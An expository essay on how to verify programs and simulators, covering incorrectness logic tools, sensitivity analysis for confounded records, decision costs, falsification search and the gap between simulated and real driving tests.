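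The word "complete" can also mislead, because logicians call a logic complete if every true statement in it has a proof. O'Hearn showed that incorrectness logic is complete in this sense, given an oracle that decides whether one condition implies another. This does not contradict Rice's theorem, because the existence of a proof for every true triple gives no method for finding the proof, or for knowing when to stop looking for one that doesn't exist.

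### An incorrectness-logic tool on real code

According to Bruni and Gori, Facebook's programmers submitted more than 100,000 changes a week, and its tools for finding errors were supposed to respond within 15 minutes without flooding developers with false reports. Le, Raad and colleagues (2022) point out in *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic* that one of these tools, Infer, tries to prove that code has no memory errors, although people use it to find errors. When a proof fails, Infer has to use rules of thumb to decide whether to report the failure.

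Le and colleagues built a tool called Pulse-X, which resembles Infer but uses a version of incorrectness logic. They had to decide which errors to report, because an error can be real but harmless. For example, a function that writes 10 to whatever memory address it receives will crash if that address is null, meaning that it points nowhere, but the rest of the program may never give it a null address. Pulse-X therefore generally reports a crash of this kind only if it can happen regardless of how other code calls the function. The condition for reporting memory leaks, where a program fails to release memory it no longer needs, is less strict.

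They tried Pulse-X on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The first test used an old version, so they could count how many of the reported problems the developers had since fixed.

| Old version of OpenSSL | Pulse-X | Infer |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 26 | 80 |
| Fixed since | 19 (73%) | 39 (49%) |

Developers fixed a larger share of Pulse-X's reports, but Infer found twice as many of the fixed errors, and only eight of those errors appeared in both tools' reports. The fix rate is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because developers may leave a real error unfixed, and some of the unfixed reports concerned code that they had since deleted.

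On a newer version of OpenSSL, Pulse-X produced 30 reports in 16 minutes. Le and colleagues judged 15 to be real errors, 10 probably false, and 5 unclear. They sent the 15 to the maintainers, who agreed that all were real and accepted fixes.

One maintainer at first called a report false because a function that requests memory would stop the program if it got none. But the steps Pulse-X had recorded led to a second function with the same name, in a different file, which did not stop the program. People can evidently also be wrong about which reports are false alarms.

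The theorem that Pulse-X's reports are true applies to an idealised version of the tool that has access to all the code, so the real tool can still raise false alarms, as it probably did ten times. When a function's code is unavailable, the real Pulse-X treats the function as if it only returned an arbitrary value and set any variables passed to it by address. Le and colleagues traced the false alarms they found to this assumption, which is an auxiliary hypothesis in Duhem's sense. Suppressing every report that involved unknown code would have removed all of these false alarms, but also the reports of 5 of the 15 real errors.

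Pulse-X also misses errors, as its design allows. It missed one error in the old version that was later fixed, because the error lay behind 20 conditional statements and two loops, and Pulse-X reached its limit on the number of paths before reaching it.

### Errors that a run cannot show

Running a program can't show that it will run forever, because a program that has run for a week might stop tomorrow. Vanegue and colleagues also note that this problem is harder than finding wrong outputs. No procedure can list exactly the programs that sometimes run forever, even with unlimited time.

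The tool Pulse∞ looks for a condition to which the program keeps returning. In one example, the program starts with x = 1 and y = 0, then adds 1 to y for as long as x is not zero. The condition "x = 1" holds again after each pass, which proves that the loop never ends, even though y keeps growing and the exact state never repeats.

Vanegue and colleagues ran Pulse∞ on more than 100 million lines of code, including the Linux kernel, and found over 30 previously unreported errors. The tool also raised 203 false alarms, roughly six for every new error. If the logic behind the tool is sound, these false alarms must come from places where the tool or the code departs from the theory. So a proof that a method never raises false alarms is weak evidence that a tool using it won't raise them, and users should ask how many false alarms the tool has raised on code like theirs.

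By default, Pulse∞ follows each loop for only three passes. On a set of benchmark programs, it found 14 of the 15 errors this way that it found with 20 passes. On OpenSSL, raising the limit from 3 to 20 increased the number of alerts from 12 to 27.

### Demanding a proof with each report

Large language models now find serious errors in programs, but they also produce so many false reports that some projects, including the file-transfer program curl, have announced that they will stop paying rewards for reported bugs. A report can be false even when many models confirm it. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes ten AI agents that unanimously confirmed a supposed security flaw in OpenSSL, which would have let an attacker learn something from how OpenSSL responded to forged messages. Another agent then compiled the program and ran three test cases. Two of them should have given different responses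 if the flaw existed, but they gave the same one. All ten agents had relied on an assumption that holds for the original message but not for forged ones. The tests refuted the prediction on which the report depended, although three tests can't show that OpenSSL has no such flaw.

A test works less well when an error appears only occasionally. *Mizzle* (Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti, 2026) gives an example in which two parts of a program run at the same time and share a stack, a list to which each adds an item before removing one. If both read the list while it is empty, the first adds its item, and the second then replaces the list with one that contains only its own item. One of them will later find the stack empty. On an eight-core computer, this error often took more than a thousand runs to appear, so a test of 300 runs would usually miss it, even though 300 runs without an error are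 enough for a bound of 1 per cent under the rule of three.

Moine and colleagues propose that a model should attach a proof in incorrectness logic to every error it reports. The proof gives one order of events that leads to the error, and a proof-checking program confirms each step, so nobody has to trust the model. They proved that no false alarm can be proved in their logic and that every incorrect execution has a proof. In their trials, an AI agent certified errors they had planted, for less than a dollar each on average. It also found and certified two unknown errors in a library for the programming language OCaml.

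These guarantees depend on a simplified description of OCaml, in which changes to memory appear in the same order to every part of a program. On real processors the order sometimes differs between parts, and the logic can't certify errors that arise only when it does.

### Logics that combine both directions

Some specifications need both a Hoare triple and an incorrectness triple. One example is the specification of a function that shuffles the deck in a card-game simulator. A Hoare triple can state that the result is always a rearrangement of the original cards, but a function that leaves the deck untouched also satisfies it. An incorrectness triple can state that every rearrangement is possible, but a function that occasionally loses a card could satisfy that. *Outcome Logic* (Zilberstein, Dreyer and Silva, 2023) uses shuffling to introduce a logic that can make both claims in one triple.

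Their example also shows that a shuffle can be wrong in two ways. It may sometimes produce something that is not a rearrangement, or it may never produce some particular rearrangement. Incorrectness logic can prove only the first kind of error, because proving the second means proving that something never happens. The die program that could never output a six had an error of the second kind, and proving it takes a Hoare triple stating that the result is always from 1 to 5. The usual labels are therefore too simple, since Hoare's logic can prove some errors and incorrectness logic can prove part of what makes a shuffle correct.

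Zilberstein and colleagues prove that any false outcome triple can be disproved within outcome logic. The logic also extends to programs that make random choices with stated probabilities, for which they consider incorrectness logic unsuitable.

Another approach is to require Q to include exactly the reachable final states. For the squaring program, Q would be "x is from −2 to 2 and y = x·x", which proves that y is never 3 and that it can be 4. *Exact Separation Logic* (2023) develops this idea for programs that manipulate memory, so that verifiers and bug finders can use the same description of a function. The drawback is that the prover can no longer forget details or ignore paths.

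Local Completeness Logic is a compromise that restricts the rule of consequence. *Relative Completeness of Incorrectness Separation Logic* (2025) explains that the restriction lets a prover recover an over-approximation from an under-approximation. In the squaring program, the runs with x = 0 and x = 2 give y = 0 and y = 4. The interval from 0 to 4 covers every possible value of y, so the prover may ignore the other three runs. She could not also ignore the run with x = 0, because the remaining interval would not cover every value. With the two runs and the interval, she can prove that y can be 4 and that it is never 5, but she cannot determine whether it can be 3.

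In 2026, Baldan and colleagues showed that their logic of abstract interpretation covers both Hoare logic and incorrectness logic as special cases. *Symbolic Execution of Constrained Horn Clauses* (2026) connects the two by using the same translation of programs into if-then rules, such as "if the program can reach the loop with x = 5, it can reach the loop with x = 6". A tool proves that an error can happen by applying the rules step by step until it derives the error. It proves that the error can't happen by finding a set of states that satisfies all the rules and excludes the error.

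The search for a proof that a program has errors and the search for a proof that it has none can use the same rules, so a tool can run them side by side and stop when either succeeds. By Rice's theorem, there will always be programs for which neither search succeeds.

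## Gaining completeness through assumptions or weaker claims

In the brake-pad example, the worst-case bounds are inconclusive for any simulator that predicts a share of stops between 0.63 and 0.93. To decide more of these cases, an assessor can assume something about the drivers, settle for a weaker claim about the simulator, or tolerate more wrong verdicts.

### A ladder of assumptions

If hard braking would have stopped a share r of the 300 gently braked cars in time, the share for the whole fleet is 0.63 + 0.3r. Any assumption that restricts r therefore narrows the range. Ignoring sampling error, the verdicts are:

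| Assumption about hard braking | Possible share for the fleet | Simulator that predicts 0.92 | Sim-90 | Sim-66 (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 to 0.93 | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| The gently braked cars would stop no more often than the others (true) | 0.63 to 0.90 | Incorrect | No verdict | No verdict |
| The two groups' rates differ by at most 0.2 (false) | 0.84 to 0.93 | No verdict | No verdict | Incorrect |
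| No unmeasured confounding (false) | 0.90 | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect |

Under the assumption that the gently braked cars would stop no more often than the others, r is at most 0.9, so the assessor can correctly refute the simulator that predicts 0.92. She can make this assumption without knowing about the brake pads, because drivers who brake gently usually have a reason.

The real difference between the groups is 0.8, so an assessor who assumes it is at most 0.2 will reject the correct simulator. If she instead assumes no unmeasured confounding, she concludes that r is exactly 0.9 and never has to abstain. She then certifies Sim-90 and rejects Sim-66, and both verdicts are wrong. She can't detect these errors from the records, because they would be the same for every value of r.

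Medical researchers have probably made the same mistake. *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017) describes a 1990 review of observational studies, which concluded that the data strongly supported the idea that dietary carotenoids reduce the risk of lung cancer. Four years later, a large randomised trial found 18 per cent more lung cancer among men who took beta carotene than among those who did not. According to the paper, the most likely explanation is that the observational studies had not adjusted enough for confounding. People who take vitamin supplements tend to be healthier and better off already.

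Stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. In the fleet, the law follows from logic. If there is no confounding, both groups of cars would stop equally often, so their rates would differ by at most 0.2 and the gently braked cars would stop no more often than the others. Anyone who doubts either of these weaker assumptions must therefore doubt the absence of confounding at least as much.

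Neither of the two weaker assumptions implies the other, so we can't rank them by logic alone. The false one gives a much narrower range, so a narrow range doesn't show that an assumption is good. The assessor would do better to ask the drivers why they braked gently. If they mention worn pads, that supports the true assumption. If they are cautious people who also service their cars more often, she should drop that assumption.

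*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes how researchers who follow Manski's advice begin with the data alone, then report how each added assumption changes the range. A reader who rejects an assumption can then use the range reported before it was added. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that researchers can also start from strong assumptions and weaken them. This produces the same ranges, but makes it tempting to stop weakening the assumptions too early.

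Critics object that the honest range is often too wide to use. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) reports that the statistician William Cochran and two colleagues suggested a worst-case analysis of unanswered survey questions in 1954, and that Cochran later played it down because the possible errors were too large for it to be useful. Manski replies that researchers in this position should admit that they can't draw the conclusions they would like. He also rejects choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits, since he knows of no serious reason to think simpler hypotheses are more often true. In the fleet, the simplest hypothesis is probably that all the cars brake alike, which favours Sim-90.

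Records can sometimes refute an assumption. In Manski's example, three doctors treat different patients, and the worst-case bounds on the survival rate under some treatment are 0.4 to 0.7 for the first doctor's patients, 0.2 to 0.6 for the second's and 0.5 to 1 for the third's. If we assume that the true rate is the same for all three groups, it must lie between 0.5 and 0.6. If a fourth doctor's bounds were 0.7 to 0.9, no single rate would fit all four groups. The assumption would then be false, and the rates for the second and fourth groups would have to differ by at least 0.1. *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018) studies how far researchers have to relax a refuted assumption before it fits the data again, and calls this the falsification point. Relaxing the assumption further gradually widens the bounds back to the worst case.

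### How strong the confounding would have to be

The assessor can work out how much confounding would change her verdict, instead of assuming that there is none. Statisticians call this *sensitivity analysis*. Zhao and colleagues trace the first formal sensitivity analysis in an observational study to the dispute about smoking. In 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic predisposition might explain why smokers get more lung cancer. The next year, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues calculated that the predisposition would have to be nine times more common among smokers than among non-smokers if smoking did no harm. Few people thought that likely, so the calculation strengthened the case against smoking.

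A model that Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006 applies this idea to simulators quite directly. It uses the odds of hard braking, which are the number of cars that braked hard for each car that braked gently. For the whole fleet, the odds are 700 to 300, or 2.33. The model assumes that the odds differ from 2.33 by at most a factor Λ, both among the cars that hard braking would stop and among those that it would not. If Λ is 1, there is no confounding, and a larger Λ allows more confounding.

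If the simulator that predicts 0.92 is right, hard braking would fail to stop 80 of the 1,000 cars. The records contain 70 cars that braked hard and failed to stop, so the other 10 braked gently. The odds of hard braking among these 80 cars are 70 to 10, or 7, which is three times the fleet's odds, so the prediction can be right only if Λ is at least 3.

If Sim-66 is right, hard braking would stop 660 cars, of which 630 braked hard and 30 braked gently. The odds that one of these cars braked hard are 21, nine times the odds for the whole fleet. Of the 340 cars that hard braking would not stop, 70 braked hard and 270 braked gently, so their odds are a ninth of the fleet's. Sim-66 can therefore be right only if Λ is at least 9.

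For values of Λ from 1 to 9, the same reasoning limits the fleet's share to between 0.93 − 0.03Λ and 0.93 − 0.03/Λ:

| Largest Λ allowed | Possible share for the fleet | Simulator that predicts 0.92 | Sim-66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| 2 | 0.870 to 0.915 | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| 3 | 0.840 to 0.920 | No verdict | Incorrect |
| 9 | 0.660 to 0.927 | No verdict | No verdict |
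| No limit | 0.630 to 0.930 | No verdict | No verdict |

The assessor can report that she rejects the first simulator unless Λ is at least 3, and Sim-66 unless it is at least 9. Readers can then apply their own views about the drivers. This is more informative than a verdict alone, but a reader who reasoned as Cornfield did might still dismiss a factor of nine as implausible and reject the correct simulator. Cornfield's argument depended on what people knew about genes and smoking, and it doesn't apply to drivers who can feel that their brakes are worn.

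The size of the factor also depends on the model. Paul Rosenbaum's older model compares the odds for any two cases with the same recorded information, while Tan's compares each case's odds with the average. The confounding in the fleet is 81 on Rosenbaum's scale (21 divided by 0.26) and 9 on Tan's. An assessor who reports a factor without naming the model could make the same confounding look either moderate or absurdly large.

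*Partial Identification of Causal Effects for Endogenous Continuous Treatments* (2025) distinguishes two questions people bring to a sensitivity analysis: how well a conclusion would survive any hidden factor at all, and what would happen if the data had included a particular factor they suspect. The second question is easier to answer with outside evidence, such as an inspection of the brake pads.

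Even modest confounding can widen the range a great deal. In one of Zhao and colleagues' simulations, about half of the yes-or-no outcomes were missing, and raising Λ from 1 to 2.7 widened the range for the average from a single value of 0.51 to 0.28–0.73.

Allowing for confounding also makes an assessor's estimates less precise when there is none. *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (Ma, Verchand and colleagues, 2026) studies how precisely one can estimate an average when some values are missing. Suppose that the values follow a normal distribution with a known standard deviation, and that a fixed share of them are missing purely by chance. If the statistician knows this, her confidence interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so going from a thousand records to a million makes it about 32 times narrower. If she has to allow for values missing for other reasons, without knowing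 how common those reasons are, the best interval shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(log n), even though the values are in fact missing only by chance. The same increase in data then makes it about 30 per cent narrower.

### Certifying a weaker claim

An assessor can use observational records to certify that a simulator's prediction about hard braking is off by no more than a certain amount, though not that it is exactly right. The true share is between 0.63 and 0.93, so Sim-90's prediction of 0.90 is off by at most 0.27. Establishing this bound counts as verification, and it requires no assumption about why the drivers braked as they did. With only 1,000 cars, the assessor has to add the margins of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which raises the bound to about 0.31 at 95 per cent confidence.

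The certificate is a poor measure of the simulator's quality, though. Sim-66 is exactly right, but its certificate is also 0.27 because, as far as the assessor knows, the true share could be as high as 0.93. A program that always prints 0.78, the midpoint of the range, would get the best possible certificate, because it can't be off by more than 0.15, half the width of the bounds. A buyer who compared simulators by their certificates would therefore favor those with outputs closest to the midpoint.

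A weak certificate is still useful when it settles a decision, as the range of possible falls in head did for the drain along the ridge. Suppose the carmaker is choosing between a system that always brakes hard and a rival known to stop 55 per cent of such cars in time. Hard braking would stop at least 63 per cent, so it is the better choice. If the rival stopped 70 per cent, the certificate would not show which system was better. The carmaker should also ask for the bounds themselves, because a prediction of 0.90 with an error of at most 0.27 implies only that the share is at least 0.63, whereas the bounds also rule out a share above 0.93.

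Another weaker claim covers only the cars whose drivers chose to brake hard. Sim-90 is right about those cars, and the records can certify this to within sampling error. That might be enough for an insurer who expects drivers to go on choosing as they do now, but it doesn't answer the question that matters to the designer of an automatic system. Manski accuses many economists of a similar switch. When they can't credibly estimate a policy's effect on everyone it would cover, they estimate its effect on a subgroup for which the data happen to give a single number. He thinks they should report a range for the effect that matters.

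### What wrong verdicts and abstentions cost

Accepting a higher error rate helps only when the obstacle is chance. For the simulator that predicts 0.95 when the true upper bound is 0.93, raising the error rate from 5 to 20 per cent would cut the records and runs needed for an even chance of rejecting it from about 18,400 of each to about 11,500. For Sim-90, which lies inside the bounds, a higher error rate would only add verdicts unrelated to whether it is right.

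Cornish and colleagues would rather draw no conclusion about a simulator than a misleading one. Whether that is wise depends on what happens after an abstention. Suppose the carmaker wants to design its braking system with a simulator, and that the costs, in millions of euros, are as follows:

| Verdict | If the simulator is adequate | If it is inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Certify | 0 | 100 (accidents and a recall) |
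| Refute | 20 (replacing a good simulator) | 0 |
| Abstain | 5 (track tests that settle the question) | 5 |

If the assessor assigns probability p to the simulator being inadequate, the expected cost is 100p for certifying it and 20(1 − p) for refuting it. Abstaining has the lowest expected cost when p is between 0.05 and 0.75, so a cautious procedure suits this carmaker.

Suppose the track is closed for the winter and the delay raises the cost of abstaining to 30 million. Abstaining is then never the cheapest option, because the carmaker could certify the simulator if p were below one sixth and refute it otherwise, at an expected cost of at most 16.7 million. In general, if a false certificate costs C and a false refutation costs R, abstaining is worthwhile for some value of p only if it costs less than CR/(C + R). Abstaining can exceed this limit when current practice is dangerous. For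 example, if the cars on the road brake badly, people may die while the assessor waits for better evidence.

Manski makes a similar complaint about medical trials. By convention, doctors keep the old treatment unless a test rejects the hypothesis that the new one is equally good. The test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting that hypothesis and often a 10 to 20 per cent chance of missing a real difference. Manski points out that there is no basis for these figures in the theory of testing, and that the theory leaves out how much patients lose from each error. He prefers to measure a procedure by its *regret*, which for a choice between two options is the probability of choosing wrongly multiplied by the loss from that choice.

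In the equivalence test on the clinic's simulator, with 100 patients and an average error of 0.4 minutes, raising the user's risk from 5 to 20 per cent cut the builder's risk from 59 to 26 per cent. Which test is better for the clinic, if it uses only a simulator that passes, depends on how the loss from using a just inadequate simulator compares with the loss from going without this adequate one. If the two losses are equal, the maximum regret is 0.59 times that loss for the stricter test and 0.26 times for the looser test. If using the inadequate simulator is ten times as harmful, the maximum regrets are 0.59 and 2.0 times the loss from going without the adequate one, so the stricter test is better. The tests have equal maximum regret when using the inadequate simulator is about three times as harmful as going without the adequate one.

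The carmaker can also choose a braking system without reaching a verdict on the simulators. Hard braking would stop between 63 and 93 per cent of the fleet, and the improved rival stops 70 per cent. Manski describes two rules for someone who doesn't trust any probability for the values in between. The *maximin* rule picks the option with the best worst case, which is the rival, since 70 is more than 63. The *minimax-regret* rule picks the option that can fall least far behind the other. This is hard braking, which can fall behind the rival by at most 7 percentage points, while the rival can fall behind hard braking by as much as 23.

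If the carmaker can install different systems in different cars, the minimax-regret choice is to put the rival in 23 per cent of them and hard braking in the rest. The fleet then does at most 5.4 percentage points worse than it would with the better system in every car. Manski admits that such a choice is reasonable but may not be the best. Here the true share for hard braking is 66 per cent, so the carmaker would have done slightly better to put the rival in every car.

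## Testing a system inside a simulator

Engineers often use a simulator to test another system, such as the program that will drive a car. The simulator's errors then affect the test results. If simulated tyres grip better than real ones, a dangerous program may pass, an outcome that *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls "false confidence". The paper uses "false alarm" for the opposite error, where a safe program fails, as may happen if simulated pedestrians are harder to detect than real ones.

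Road tests alone are not a practical alternative. According to the same survey, it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show that a driving program's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers, and a change to the software can require new evidence.

### Searching for a failure

Suppose a car must not go faster than 120 in its first 20 seconds. An assessor could run the simulator with random inputs and wait for a violation, but engineers usually turn the requirement into a number and search. If v(t) is the speed at time t, the number is the smallest value of 120 − v(t) over the run:

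> margin = min (120 − v(t)), for t from 0 to 20 seconds

If the margin is negative, the car went too fast at some point, and the run is a counterexample. If it is positive, its size shows how close the car came to going too fast, so an optimiser can keep changing the inputs to lower it. *Testing* usually means checking inputs already chosen, whereas this kind of falsification searches for an input that makes the system fail. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) traces the idea of using optimisation for this search to the introduction of such margins.

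*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses this requirement as its main example. The requirement comes from a competition between falsification tools, and the simulated car has an automatic transmission. The optimiser sets the throttle at seven moments and the brake at three, and the simulator joins these ten values into smooth curves. The first run below is invented, and the other two come from the paper. None of the three uses the brake.

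| Throttle | Highest speed in the first 20 seconds | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Half throughout | 85 | +35 |
| Full for about 17 seconds, then easing off | 119.58 | +0.42 |
| Full throughout | 120.21 | −0.21 |

The second run meets the requirement, although the car passes 120 shortly after the 20 seconds are up. An assessor who saw only "pass" for the first two runs would not know that the second had almost failed. The margin shows that more throttle brings the car closer to failing, and the third run is the counterexample.

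When a requirement has several parts, their margins have to be combined. If two conditions must both hold, the combined margin is the smaller of the two. If something must happen at least once within a period, the margin is the largest value over that period. Taking the smaller margin can misdirect the optimiser when the parts have different units. Suppose the engine must also stay below 4,000 revolutions a minute, and a run comes within 200 of that limit and within 10 of the speed limit. The combined margin is 10, so the optimiser tries to reduce the speed margin, even though the engine is proportionally closer to its limit (5 per cent away, compared with 8 per cent for speed).

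### When the search finds nothing

A counterexample is good evidence about the simulated car because anyone can rerun the same input, but a search that finds none is much harder to interpret.

The competition gives each tool ten attempts at each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. On the speed requirement, random sampling found no counterexample in ten attempts. The best tool in the competition needed 4.8 simulations on average. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built a tool that uses a large language model to propose the next input, and it found a counterexample on the first simulation every time. It had the advantage of information that one of the inputs was a throttle.

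By the rule of three, 15,000 random simulations without a failure put the failure rate below about 1 in 5,000. But this rate applies to a driver who picks pedal positions at random, and a driver in a hurry may well use full throttle. Random sampling rarely produces such inputs. If a counterexample needs three throttle settings and one brake setting to be in the most extreme 5 per cent of their ranges, a random draw has about a 1 in 160,000 chance of meeting all four conditions.

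A guided search doesn't support even that kind of rate, because its inputs are not random. On a requirement for a neural-network controller, the language-model tool found one counterexample in 997 simulations. If these had been random draws, the assessor could have put the failure rate below about 0.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But random sampling found a counterexample about once every 39 simulations, a rate of about 2.6 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the competition lets each tool describe the inputs in its own way. The tool had evidently run most of its simulations on inputs that were less likely than average to cause a failure.

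A tool's success on one requirement also does not reliably predict its success on another. On a requirement about gear changes in the same simulated car, the language-model tool found no counterexample in ten attempts of up to 100 simulations each, while the best competition tool found one in each of its ten attempts, after about nine simulations on average.

### What carries over to the real system

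To show that no input breaks a requirement, the assessor needs a proof that covers every input. That proof is about the simulated system, and whether it also holds for the real system depends on how the simulator's possible behaviours relate to the real system's.

Suppose a driverless bus brakes as hard as the road allows from 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour). If the coefficient of friction is μ, the bus stops in 15²/(2 × 9.81 × μ) metres. On the real route, μ varies between 0.5 and 0.8. Suppose also that the simulators below get only friction wrong, and that the assessor checks every value in each simulator's range.

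| | Longest stop | Stops within 30 m? | Within 25 m? | Within 20 m? | Within 18 m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real route (μ from 0.5 to 0.8) | 22.9 m | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Simulator with μ from 0.4 to 0.9 | 28.7 m | Yes | No (false alarm) | No | No |
| Simulator with μ from 0.6 to 0.7 | 19.1 m | Yes | Yes | Yes (false confidence) | No |

The simulator with the wide range over-approximates the real route, so a bus that always stops in time in this simulator will also do so on the route. The simulator with the narrow range under-approximates the route, so any failure it produces can really happen. Proofs about programs follow the same pattern.

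An ordinary simulator includes some behaviour that the real system never shows and leaves out some that it does. Suppose the simulator's friction ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, which includes roads more slippery than any on the bus's route but leaves out those with the best grip. The simulated bus would sometimes fail to stop within 25 metres, a false alarm because the real bus always can on its route. The simulator would also give false confidence if the bus must never slow down by more than 7 metres per second squared, to keep standing passengers from falling. Its hardest stop is 5.9, while the hardest real one is 7.8.

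In practice, a simulator differs from the real world in many ways besides friction, and nobody can list everything a pedestrian might do. An interventionally correct simulator would at least give the right failure rates, but observational records aren't enough to certify that a simulator is interventionally correct. So when a search finds a failure, engineers have to reproduce it on the real system before they can attribute it to the driving program.

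### Replaying simulated cases

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes an early test of this approach. The researchers built a simulator of a test track in California, in which a self-driving car turns right while a pedestrian steps into the road, hesitates and walks on. The car meets the requirement if its centre stays more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's. They simulated 1,294 cases, which differed in when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. About 2 per cent were unsafe. The researchers then chose seven cases and ran them on the track with a real car and a dummy.

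| Result in the simulator | Cases | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with only safe cases nearby | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulator was useful for choosing which cases to test on the track. Eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half day for about 25 runs, so they could not have tried 1,294 cases there.

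A single safe replay is not enough to dismiss a simulated failure. In one of the two unsafe cases, the real car hit the dummy in the first run, came too close in the second, and was safe in the third and fourth. An engineer who replayed the case only once would have had about an even chance of calling it a false alarm. If a real failure appears in half of all replays, an engineer needs five replays to bring the chance of missing it below 5 per cent.

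The safe results are weaker evidence. In one case the simulated car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but the real car came within 1.94 metres in one run on the track. All five runs of the safest cases were safe, but even if the runs were independent, the failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent.

A pass in simulation would be stronger evidence if there were a known limit on how far a real run can depart from the simulated one. If the real car's distance from the pedestrian were always within 1 metre of the simulated distance, a simulated margin of more than 1 metre would guarantee that the real car was safe. Fremont and colleagues measured the greatest deviation between real and simulated paths for four runs, combining errors in position (in metres) and timing (in seconds). The averages were between about 5 and 11, while the largest simulated margin in the seven cases was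 3.45 metres. They concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough to give guarantees about the real car. Small deviations in all four runs would not have been enough either, because the guarantee needs a limit that holds for every run.

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) compared a simulator with reality using a small car on indoor tracks. They tested two driving programs. One is a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering and throttle commands. The other finds obstacles with a depth sensor and plans a path around them. Besides the simulator and the real track, they tried two mixtures: a real car receiving simulated sensor data, and a real car with virtual objects added to its real sensor data. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

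| Program and course | Failures in the simulator | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual objects added | Failures in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera program, difficult course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera program, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth-sensor program, difficult course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

In the other three combinations of program and course, no run failed under any of the conditions they tested.

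In the simulator, the camera program failed on a course that the real car completed every time, and succeeded in a room where the real car always left the lane. Repeating the simulation would not have exposed either error, because the simulator gave the same result every time.

Adding virtual objects to real sensor data gave the right number of failures in every case. This is encouraging, but the numbers are small. The method also requires a real car and a place to drive it, which removes part of the reason for simulating.

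To find the cause of the depth-sensor program's failures, Lambertenghi and colleagues gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs, as the simulated car already had. The failures therefore came from how the program detected obstacles, and they had not appeared in simulation because the simulator supplied ideal sensor data. So a simulator can be good enough for testing how a program plans but bad for testing what it detects. The practitioners in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, also judge a simulator's fidelity by the purpose of the test.

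Few researchers check whether simulated and real tests give the same verdict. The survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues covers 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Of these, 107 compare sensor data or what a program detects in that data. Only 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions, and 8 report how often a system passed its tests or a human had to take over. More realistic images may make verdicts more accurate, but a study that measures only the images can't show whether they do.

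### Simulators that learn from recordings

Some newer simulators, called *world models*, learn from recordings to predict what will happen next, instead of using equations of motion written by an engineer. A world model for driving can generate video of what a car's camera would see after each steering or braking command, and developers have begun to test driving programs inside such videos.

*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of evidence that developers should supply before anyone relies on a simulator's verdicts. Each level requires the ones before it.

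- **Level 0:** The video looks realistic and stays coherent over time.
- **Level 1:** The simulated world responds to commands, so different commands lead to different futures.
- **Level 2:** The developers state the conditions and the length of time for which the responses are valid, and check them against the real world. The simulator detects and refuses inputs outside those conditions.
- **Level 3:** When a test fails, the assessor can tell whether the world model or the driving program was at fault.
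- **Level 4:** Under the stated conditions, good results in simulation predict good results in reality. Only at this level does a verdict count as evidence of safety.

The simulator's videos must first be realistic, but realism alone doesn't support any claim about the driving program. The usual realism scores compare a set of generated videos with a set of real ones and ignore the program's commands. If the program commands a left turn and the video shows the car continuing smoothly down the road, the video may score well even though the program is being evaluated on something it did not do.

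Oefinger and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in two driving world models, Vista and Epona, which they ran on 400 clips.

| | Vista (2024) | Epona (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from real video, standard score (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| The same, with more weight on motion | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Clips that show the commanded manoeuvre (chance would be 12.5%) | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
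| Time before the average error exceeds half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's videos look better, but Epona follows commands better, so someone who chose by appearance would choose the worse simulator for testing. Two models are enough to show that the rankings can differ, but not how often they do. The comparison also wasn't perfectly even, because Oefinger and colleagues scored existing videos for Vista but generated Epona's themselves. They also relied on another program to recognise the manoeuvres.

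Judging by these figures, neither model is close to usable for testing. Even Epona shows the wrong manoeuvre in nearly half of the clips, and it drifts by more than half a lane after about three seconds. In the hesitating-pedestrian test, the pedestrian didn't set off until at least seven seconds after the car.

These measurements also compare the video only with the command, not with what a real car would do. Oefinger and colleagues did not check the rest of level 2 or any part of levels 3 and 4. They describe their standard as "prescriptive rather than empirical" and have yet to establish whether the five levels are sufficient or in the right order.

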